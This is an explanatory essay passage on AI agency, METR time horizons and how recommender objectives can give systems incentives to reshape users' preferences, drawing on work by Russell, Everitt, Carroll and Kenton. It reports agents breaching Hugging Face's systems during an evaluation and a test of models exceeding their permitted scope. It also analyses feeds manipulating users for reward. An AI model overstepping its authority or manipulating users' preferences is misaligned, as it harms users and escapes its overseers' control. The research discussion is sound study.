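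In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that this progress is becoming harder to measure. The models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

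The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR also warns in its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some models late or skip them, so the longest published horizon may not belong to the most capable model.

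AI systems perform much less impressively in ordinary work. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use to calculate that their systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes and 9 minutes respectively. The OpenAI figure would be lower without his allowance for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. METR's timings may also explain part of the gap, since an expert in a field can finish some of METR's tasks much faster than the generally skilled people whose times it uses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) similarly reports that Anthropic told METR staff, who examined its internal data between August and October 2026, that its research advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that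 autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

Models have the longest horizons mostly on tasks where someone else has specified success precisely enough to check it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI agents already have goals of their own, which would mean that the models aren't only pursuing other people's goals. According to the paper, an agent pursues a task as it understands it and develops subgoals along the way, and its final objectives come from a mixture of training, company instructions, user prompts and stored memories that no human fully controls.

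They are right that a request rarely determines everything, as the four flats show. But subgoals are weak evidence that a system has chosen its own ends. The woman's agent may set itself the subgoal of finding a landlord's phone number, but it has no further use for the number if she cancels the search. Cases in which systems exceed their authority are more troubling. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its newer model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so at a rate of 48%, and Astra at a rate of 0%. OpenAI was testing its own product, and even the 48% doesn't show that the model had chosen a new goal, because a system can break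 the rules to finish the task it was given.

A system's planning ability therefore doesn't determine how much control it has over its goal. If a programmer gives an agent a set of tests that her software must pass, the agent may do the equivalent of a day's skilled work without any say in what counts as success. A far simpler program can replace a user's goal with hardly any planning, for example by deciding that she would be happier in a shared house.

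## When changing the user pays better than serving the user

In the model of robots that sometimes disobey, the woman's preferences never change, so a robot can raise its reward only by finding her a better flat. If her preferences could change, a robot rewarded for how much she likes her flat could also raise its reward by getting her to like the draughty one.

### Russell's argument about clicks

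Stuart Russell applied this idea to feeds in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Suppose a feed is trained with a reward for every click. Whether someone clicks depends on the person as well as the video, and some people click more readily than others. If the videos a person watches make her click more readily, a policy that changes her in this way can get more clicks over time than one that serves her existing tastes, and the training will favour it.

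A feed can get many more clicks just by making a user more predictable. Suppose a viewer wants news on half his evenings and chess on the other half, and the feed can't predict which. Whichever it puts first, he clicks half the time, so the feed gets about 15 clicks in 30 evenings. Now suppose that showing chess first for ten evenings would make him always want chess. The feed would get about 5 clicks in those ten evenings and 20 in the next twenty, for a total of 25. The extra clicks come from better guesses, so he needn't enjoy his evenings any more than before.

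Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper on recommenders gives two further reasons why some tastes lead to more engagement than others. There may be more content for one taste than for another, and someone with a strong taste for one kind of video may engage more than someone with mild tastes.

The feed can do all this without understanding people. In reinforcement learning, a policy that happens to make viewers more predictable earns more reward, and training strengthens it just as it would strengthen a better guess about what they like. But the argument assumes that people can be moved towards the tastes that bring the most reward, and that the extra clicks outweigh any lost while their tastes are changing. It also covers only which policy would score best, not whether an actual system would find and follow that policy.

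### Tracing the reward through the user

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of how a system's decision leads to its reward. It has nodes for the decision, for the reward (or "utility") and for whatever else matters, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow into the decision shows what the system knows when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a feed that picks posts to maximise clicks. The posts can affect clicks by two routes:

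posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

A reader may click on a post because it suits her, but the post can also change her opinions, which then affect what she clicks on. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. If so, posts that stir strong feelings would get clicks by changing her opinions.

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if controlling that variable is a means to its reward. Formally, there is one on a variable *X* if, for some alternative decision *d*, every optimal policy satisfies

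E[*U*(*X*ᵈ) | *c*] ≠ E[*U* | *c*]

Here E is the expected value, *U* is the reward, and *c* is what the system knows when it decides. *X*ᵈ is the value *X* would have had if the system had chosen *d*. The left side therefore gives the reward if *X* had that value but the system's actual decision still had all its other effects.

Suppose 50% of readers would click on a calm post and 80% on an angry one, so the feed picks the angry one. If the angry post left readers with the same opinions as the calm one would have, 60% would click. The other 20 percentage points come from the change in readers' opinions, so the feed has an instrumental control incentive on those opinions.

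Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. "Allows" means that some choice of numbers would produce the incentive, so the real numbers may not produce it even when the path exists.

Requiring the path to start at the decision fixed a fault in earlier work. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used a looser notion that covered any variable the system would benefit from setting at will. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this includes variables the system can't affect. For example, a feed might get more clicks if its users had arrived with different opinions, but its posts can't change what users thought before they arrived.

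Systems that do what users ask can also have an incentive to change what users want. A booking assistant rewarded according to a traveller's satisfaction rating could raise that rating by persuading her that a five-hour journey is restful. If it were instead rewarded for buying the cheapest ticket on Friday, its reward would depend on the fares, and changing her preferences would not increase it.

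Everitt and colleagues propose changing the reward to remove the feed's incentive to change the user. Developers would train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the feed for the clicks this model predicts instead of actual clicks. The feed could then increase its reward by showing the user what she already likes, but not by changing what she likes. If the model learned from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, however, the effects of those posts would still influence the reward. One precaution would be to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the feed offered that post on its own.

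The diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is, so a path that adds one click in a million looks the same as a path that adds half of all clicks. Whoever draws them also has to know what causes what.

### A model in which the user can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model that puts numbers on the choice between serving a person and changing him. Russell is one of the co-authors. The model has five parts:

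- a set of states *s*, which describe the world outside the person
- a set of preference parameters θ, which describe the person
- a set of actions *a* that the system can take
- transition probabilities *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which give the chance that an action turns the current *s* and θ into a new *s*′ and θ′
- a reward function *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each θ, which gives the score that the person as described by θ would assign to that step

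Standard models in reinforcement learning have a single reward function. When a person's preferences can change, different versions of that person can give the same event different scores. Each version can also judge situations in which the person would have different preferences. For example, a man who has never gambled can hate the idea of becoming a contented gambler, even though he wouldn't mind once he was one.

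The parameter θ covers anything about a person that affects his scores, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so a change in θ isn't always a change in preference. Carroll and colleagues accept this because techniques for learning people's rewards from their behaviour can't fully separate preferences from beliefs and moods either.

To define influence, they use an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different paths that θ could take over time:

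P(path of θ | π) ≠ P(path of θ | inaction)

An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every optimal policy under that objective influences the person. Inaction is easy to specify in a small model, but specifying it for a real feed again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

The incentive to influence, as Carroll and colleagues define it, is broader than the instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. Suppose developers reward a feed only for being unpredictable. The best policy shows random videos, which may change people in ways that showing nothing wouldn't. The feed would then have an incentive to influence its users, although changing them doesn't increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects can also do harm. The narrower one is more informative for judging agency because it picks out cases in which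 changing the user helps to earn the reward.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and inaction returns him to his ordinary self. The appendix contains a second example that it calls mathematically identical, and the scores there are as follows:

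| Who is judging | System does nothing | System exposes him |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants the exposure, even at times when he would be a conspiracy theorist, while conspiracy theorist Bob always wants it, even at times when he would be ordinary. No policy is best by both sets of scores, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases *normatively ambiguous*.

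Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, which adds up the scores that Bob gives at each step as the person he is then:

*R*_θ₀(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + *R*_θ₁(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + …

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning in effect do this, because each click comes from the user as he is when he clicks. If Bob starts out ordinary, the totals are:

| Horizon | Nothing at every step | Exposure at every step |
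|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

No mixture of the two actions beats the better of these totals. Exposing Bob costs 110 points at the first step, compared with doing nothing, and gains 90 at each later step. Two later steps are enough to cover the cost, so from a horizon of three onwards the best policy makes Bob a conspiracy theorist. (A table in the appendix lists influence as optimal at every horizon in this example, but that contradicts both these scores and the main text.)

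The influence in this best policy is also goal-directed. If exposure did not change Bob, he would score it at −100 every time, and the best policy would be to do nothing.

Even if the scores are right, the fact that 100 is more than 30 justifies making Bob a conspiracy theorist only if a point from one Bob is worth as much as a point from the other. Another example from Carroll and colleagues makes that assumption look less plausible. A person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced he scores them at 25 and 20. He prefers inaction both times. Three steps of inaction earn 15, but influencing him twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximising real-time reward would therefore overrule a preference that he holds before and after the change. His being happier afterwards might justify this, but the scores would have to measure happiness, and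 clicks may not.

Another example is mathematically identical to Bob's but feels very different. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants them and is glad of the earlier ones. Many people would side with energetic Diana but with ordinary Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we may not be able to tell which influence is right from the formal structure alone.

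### What happens when the horizon is long enough

Bob's case depends on the chosen scores, but the paper also proves a more general result, its Theorem 1. It applies to a finite model with two versions of a person, θ₀ and θ₁, who starts as θ₀. Each action has a certain outcome. The person becomes θ₁ only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a state that it can reach, and he can never change back. Let *r̄* be the average real-time reward per step as the horizon grows without limit. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

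*r̄*(π, *s*′, θ₁) − max *r̄*(π₀, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε

where *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*′ is the state just after the influencing action, ε is a positive number, and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes the person. If the condition holds, maximising real-time reward creates an incentive to influence once the horizon is long enough.

In words, if the changed person can yield more reward per step than the original person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by changing him. The system gives up reward once to change him, but its advantage grows with every further step. The theorem doesn't quite apply to Bob, because he reverts when the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the two averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply.

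The advantage per step can be tiny. Suppose a feed loses 50 clicks by changing a viewer and afterwards gets one extra click per hundred videos. It would break even after 5,000 videos, or 50 days for someone who watches 100 a day. But the theorem doesn't establish that real users meet its condition. If changed users are worth no more than unchanged ones, it gives no reason to expect an incentive to change them.

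### Would a shorter horizon solve the problem?

Bob is safe from a system that looks only one or two steps ahead, so keeping horizons short is a natural remedy. Carroll and colleagues agree that this can help. A system can't learn during training to influence users in ways that take more steps than its horizon, and influence that lowers reward now but raises it later may no longer be worthwhile.

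The simulations in the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues also give the remedy some support. A long-horizon recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove simulated users' preferences towards one spot, and a *myopic* recommender, which considers only the immediate reward, did the same to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, the long-horizon system did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a system they penalised for shifting preferences.

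Clickbait helps explain why a myopic system can still do damage. The example is the paper's, but the numbers here are invented. Suppose a trusting reader gives a site 5 clicks on a day of honest headlines and 8 on a day of clickbait. Clickbait disillusions her, and from the next day on she gives the site 2 clicks a day whatever it shows. A system with a horizon of one day picks clickbait because it gets 8 clicks instead of 5. A system with a horizon of two days picks honest headlines today, because following them with clickbait tomorrow gets 5 + 8 = 13 clicks, while clickbait today gets 8 + 2 = 10. If it makes a new two-day plan each morning, it keeps putting off the clickbait and never uses it.

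A longer horizon removes the problem here because the losses from influence come later than the gains. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a system with a longer horizon might instead learn to form addictive habits in users, which takes too many steps for a myopic system to learn. When a feed could influence people in several ways, both lengthening and shortening the horizon may be unsafe.

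Even for a single kind of influence, the effect of the horizon can be hard to guess. In one of the paper's constructed cases, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 at the third, with the reward falling by 1 point at each later step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who checked only horizons of 5 and 16 would miss the incentive to influence.

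Developers may also be wrong about how short their system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube picked each video without planning later ones, but it based the choice on the video's predicted effect on the length of the whole session. That prediction depends on what the system will show next and how the viewer will respond. If the company repeatedly retrains the predictor on the resulting sessions and redeploys the system, each round improves the policy for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that under idealised conditions this process converges on the policy that reinforcement learning would seek. Real platforms may fall well short of those conditions, since their predictions contain errors and their users and content keep changing.

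### Could the system serve only the original wish?

Another remedy is to judge everything by what the user wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *initial reward*. It resembles the proposal to reward a feed for the clicks a user would have made with their original preferences. It seems to suit systems that carry out requests especially well, since their target is based on something the user has already said.

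In one of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If it refuses, it follows her first request but disobeys her latest one. An assistant that aimed to maximise her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health until she ate badly without guilt. She would end up satisfied, though she might have been horrified by that outcome when she made her first request.

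Serving the initial preference can also trap a person. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants. By his scores at that time, the best policy is to expose him to conspiracy theories at every step. If he returned to his ordinary self, the system would keep exposing him and turn him into a conspiracy theorist again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because the system would have kept his answer the same.

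An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows a danger other than lock-in. In the paper's version, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. The initial-reward objective favours encouraging him to become a poet and then to stay one for as long as the system runs. By carrying out his wish, the assistant turns him into someone who no longer wants to be a poet. He then scores each further step at −10, but those scores don't count under this objective.

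The change in Derek's ambition is a side effect, because his assistant would encourage him just as much if writing poetry left that ambition intact. Bob's change is also a side effect when he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, because his original scores favour exposure whether or not it changes him. But when he starts out ordinary and the system maximises real-time reward, it exposes him only because doing so changes him. Scoring by the initial preference therefore removes the system's reason to aim at changing the user, but the system can still change him a great deal.

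### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ in whose scores count. The table gives the results for Bob when he starts out ordinary and the horizon is at least three steps, and for Derek when the horizon is at least two.

| Objective | Scores that count | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
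| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have given under inaction | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the policy may not influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
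| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward has some appeal, since people often judge things better in hindsight. But it gives a system even more freedom to change the user than real-time reward does, because the user's scores from before the change don't count at all. A system using final reward would convert Bob even at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

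Natural shifts reward at least lets people move on from their initial preferences, but it doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if the system had done nothing. Privileged reward works well if the designers choose the right version of the person, but they would have to know which version is right.

ParetoUD, one of two objectives that the paper introduces, allows influence if no version of the person objects. Its first requirement is that a policy be *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that every version expects at least as much from it as from inaction:

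EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of θ. The other requirement is that no unambiguously desirable policy be better for one version and at least as good for all the rest. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook that Taylor might become would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching, but every version thinks that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

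Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives in the table certain to leave both Bob and Derek alone. They also leave Diana on the couch, since tired Diana objects to being nudged. Under ParetoUD, any version of a person can veto changes that would make things worse by that version's standards, so in many settings only inaction would be allowed. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

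The paper's examples are very small. They prove that each objective fails in some case, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people, and someone may yet propose a better ninth objective. The paper expresses cautious optimism because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without first settling on a theory of how.

The model also can't directly represent meta-preferences, which Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing in future work. Tired Diana might dislike every nudge and still want to become someone who welcomes them, while ordinary Bob might be appalled at the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Those wishes could justify treating the two differently, even though their scores are the same.

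## Tests of agency, applied to both kinds of system

A system that exposes ordinary Bob to conspiracy theories only because doing so changes him has some claim to be an agent. A booking assistant aims to get a ticket, and it would buy it differently if the ticket site worked differently. Whether either is an agent, and whether one is more of an agent than the other, depends on the account of agency used, and the main accounts set very different standards.

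### Belief and desire

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the most demanding of the well-known accounts of agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he held that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". A woman who moves her head may be agreeing with someone or shaking an insect off her ear, depending on her reasons. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) illustrates the causes of an action with a simple case in which someone reaches for a cup because she wants coffee and believes there is coffee in it.

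A machine therefore needs beliefs and desires before it can act at all. A feed that sorts videos by predicted watch time has numbers about the viewer, which count as beliefs only on a generous definition. An assistant that writes "the 8.15 has sold out, so I'll try the 9.02" at least produces a sentence with the form of a belief and a plan based on it, though people dispute whether the assistant has any such belief.

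Even if we grant both systems beliefs and desires, the feed may have made the man a chess fan unintentionally, as in the case of alerting the burglar. To have shaped his preferences intentionally, the feed must have picked the video partly because doing so would change his taste. The booking assistant meets this test more easily, because the woman asked it to buy the cheapest ticket. On Davidson's account, then, an ordinary feed is a weaker candidate for agency than the booking assistant.

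Many philosophers think this standard is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* attributes recent interest in the topic partly to resistance to equating agency with intentional action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of jumping up to dance when the music starts, which people do with no prior plan. They also describe a hierarchical view, associated with Frankfurt, on which a dog that eats when hungry has one kind of agency and a person who asks herself why she eats under stress has another. On this view, a booking assistant that never questions its request and a feed that never questions its objective would both have only the dog's kind of agency.

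### When a goal is a useful description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an *intentional stance*, in which we explain and predict a system's behaviour by treating it as pursuing a goal. This avoids the question of what is really inside the system, and for some systems it is the most useful way to understand them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) also summarises his physical stance, in which we consider what a thing is made of, and his design stance, in which we consider how it was meant to work.

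The design stance is enough for a chronological feed, because the rule "newest first" predicts everything it will show, and assuming that it has a goal adds nothing. Nobody could list in advance what a booking assistant will do when the train sells out, the payment fails and the site requires a postcode, but assuming that it is trying to buy the cheapest ticket for Friday predicts its behaviour well. A feed trained on watch time also follows a formula, but one with far too many numbers for anyone to work through by hand. Most people would predict it better by assuming that it shows whatever keeps the user watching.

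Goals are too easy to attribute to a system. Abel and colleagues point out that we could say a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a formal version of the idea, in which something counts as an agent if its behaviour becomes shorter to describe once we assume it has an objective. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) find two faults in this definition. First, a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice already has a very short description, so assuming an objective doesn't shorten it. Second, the definition considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe may count as an agent for reducing the flow of water. Similarly, a feed could happen to give people tastes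 that suit its owner, even though nobody designed or trained it to do so.

### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted to discuss the good and evil that software does without first settling whether it has free will or mental states. They test for agency by looking for three properties. A system is *interactive* if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, *autonomous* if it can change its state without a stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system has these properties depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer chooses to track.

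A chronological feed is interactive because new posts change it. It does nothing unprompted if other people's posts count as stimuli. It is not adaptable, because its sorting rule never changes. A recommender that its company retrains every night is adaptable if we watch it for a month, but not if we watch it for an evening.

An assistant is a more awkward case. Suppose the woman tells it at the start of a long conversation never to book anything before eight. It appears to have changed its rules if we track only what she types and what it books, but if we track the numbers inside the model, its rules are the same and it just has more text to work from.

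None of the three properties concerns what the system affects. A spam filter that retrains itself overnight could satisfy them as well as a feed that changes the tastes of millions of people.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also do without mental states, but they replace the yes-or-no question with a profile. They rate a system from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Efficacy* combines how much a system can affect its environment with how much that environment matters to people. *Goal complexity* rises when a system has to break a goal into parts and balance them, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can handle. They rate four systems:

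| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The two language models are long out of date, but the ratings still show why there may be no single answer to which system has more agency. AlphaGo is rated higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on every other property.

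Changing what people want would mainly raise a system's efficacy. A feed works in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a mediated environment, where a system affects the outside world only through people. On their scale, minor effects in such an environment rate a 2 and substantial, lasting ones rate a 3, so a feed that gets a man to tap on one video might rate a 2, and a feed that leaves him with a lasting love of chess might rate a 3. The other three ratings needn't change, since the feed may still be doing one narrow task with one simple score.

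Requests can instead raise goal complexity by adding a condition, such as "without changing trains", or by requiring the system to trade cost against time. The top level requires a system to generate its own goals without limit, which no booking assistant does. It also requires interpreting underspecified objectives, as an assistant does when it works out what someone means by "a cheap flat".

### The mouse on the ice

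The idea that influence is goal-directed if the system would adjust it comes from Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe got wider.

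Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves as it chose with a probability of 75% and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left with a probability of 10%. The mouse's chances of finding it are:

choosing right = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

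choosing left = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese will therefore choose right, but so will a mouse that always turns right. To tell them apart, an experimenter can put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough attempts to learn this. Choosing left now succeeds 70% of the time, so a mouse that wants the cheese will switch. The experimenter could also leave the cheese where it was and change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese should then choose left, because it will usually end up on the right. A mouse that learns to do this is choosing its direction for its effect.

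Kenton and colleagues draw this as a graph with two layers. One layer contains the events of a single attempt, which are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The other contains the *mechanisms* behind those events, which are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. An arrow from the slipperiness to the decision rule means that the mouse would choose by a different rule if the ice were more or less slippery. The mouse can learn about a change to a mechanism because it lasts over many attempts, while a change to a single event comes too late for the mouse to learn about it.

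The graph can also separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese appear at random, no matter where the mouse is standing. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Similarly, if people's clicks no longer depended on their tastes, a feed trained on clicks would have no reason to keep adjusting to how tastes change, so changing them was only a means. A feed that a government had trained to spread a taste for military parades would keep adjusting, because it was trained to produce that taste.

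Given enough experiments of this kind, the method provably identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals, but only under strong assumptions. For example, agents must choose the best policy available and be able to find out about each change. Experimenters also can't directly set how real users react to videos. Kenton and colleagues expect the method to work best where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations, and they also use it for thought experiments.

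When a human and a robot share exactly the same reward, as the human and the obedient or disobedient robots did in the work of Milli and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues' test wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a fault to fix, and it is one if we want to count the agents. But the result fits the idea that a system with no goal apart from its user's is something like an extension of the user.

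### A recommender that relies on a model of its users

Everitt and colleagues used a causal influence diagram to argue that it is safe to reward a feed for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found that this conclusion depends on how the company gets that model, which the diagram left out.

In the earlier example, 50% of readers click the calm post and 80% click the angry one, but only 60% would click the angry one if it didn't change their opinions. Suppose the company trains its model on the records of past readers. In those records, 80% clicked the angry post, so the model predicts 80% and the feed picks that post.

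Now suppose people were different, and the change in their opinions lowered clicks on the angry post by 20 percentage points instead of raising them. The records would show 40%, the model would predict 40%, and the feed would pick the calm post. What the feed shows therefore depends on how its posts change people:

how posts change people → what the model predicts → what the feed shows

The feed's influence on its readers is goal-directed by Kenton and colleagues' test, because the feed would choose differently if people changed differently in response. This holds even though the feed is never rewarded for the current reader's clicks, since it has, in effect, learned from what happened to earlier readers.

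Kenton and colleagues think that Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind another way of producing the predictions. If the predictions somehow excluded the effect of changed opinions, the model would give the angry post 60% in both cases. The feed would pick it both times, and any change in opinions would be a side effect. The original claim about incentives can therefore be right, but only for a model whose predictions exclude that effect. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are reliable guides to incentives only if no mechanism other than the decision rules depends on another mechanism. This example didn't meet that condition, because the reward depended on how people change.

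The correction makes the influence on a reader's opinions a side effect, but it doesn't protect her from it. Under either design, she sees the angry post and her opinions change by the same amount. The designs differ only in what the feed would have done if people were different, so she can't tell from her screen which one she is using.

Goal-directed influence isn't always bad. Carroll and colleagues penalised one of their simulated recommenders for shifting preferences. It passes the same test, because it would choose different items if they changed people differently. Passing shows that a system's choices depend on how they would change the user, but not whether the system is trying to cause that change or avoid it.

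### Four systems and a lost audience

Suppose again that chess videos turn people into chess fans, who then watch less video overall. Would a feed trained or designed to hold people's attention stop leading them towards chess?

A chronological feed would keep sorting by time whatever happened to its audience, though the people who built it might change it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater has been altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. Similarly, if a company chose a chronological feed because of its effect on users, the feed and the company would pass together, which raises the question of whether the company is the real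 agent.

A click predictor is harder to judge. Its company might retrain it every week on records of which videos people clicked. If people got tired of chess and stopped clicking on it, the next version would rank chess lower, so the predictor and its retraining together adapt to clicks. But the chess fans in the example still click on chess when they open the app. They just open it less often, and a record of clicks per video shown omits the evenings when they stayed away. The predictor would keep recommending chess, and the loss of viewing would be a side effect. If the predictor instead estimated how much each person will watch over the next month, retraining could pick up the loss and the feed would show less chess.

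We should judge the predictor and the program that ranks the videos as a pair. The system's owner might object that neither is trying to influence anybody, since the predictor is scored only on accuracy and the ranking program merely follows its predictions. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement in reinforcement learning, where a *critic* estimates how much reward each action will bring and an *actor* takes the action with the highest estimate. Together, the two pick actions for the reward they bring. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent would miss this and conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the world, because the critic's score depends on the accuracy of its advice.

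A recommender trained by reinforcement learning over a long enough horizon would learn during training to stop recommending the chess videos, because they turn viewers into fans who watch less and so produce less reward. This is goal-directed influence on preferences, since the recommender would be shaping viewers' tastes as a means of increasing watch time.

After training, however, developers often freeze the policy, so the rule for picking videos no longer changes. If people's reactions to chess changed the next day, the frozen policy would continue as before. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, while the training process is. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it is informative because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the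 process that made them.

This distinction may not matter to the man on the sofa. A letter written to persuade him can still do so after its author dies, though its argument can't change if he is unmoved. A frozen policy can steer him in much the same way. Other recommenders keep learning while they run. A *bandit algorithm*, for example, repeatedly picks an option, observes the reward and adjusts its later picks. Such a system passes the test by itself, with no separate training process to include.

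### Can an assistant pass on its own?

The parameters of the language model behind a booking assistant usually stay fixed during a conversation too. But suppose the ticket site has swapped its buttons, so that "continue" now cancels the booking. The assistant presses it, finds an empty basket, and uses the other button from then on. The woman could also tell it about the swap. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to inform humans that their actions have new consequences because we can do it in ordinary language, and this is also true of an assistant, though not of a thermostat.

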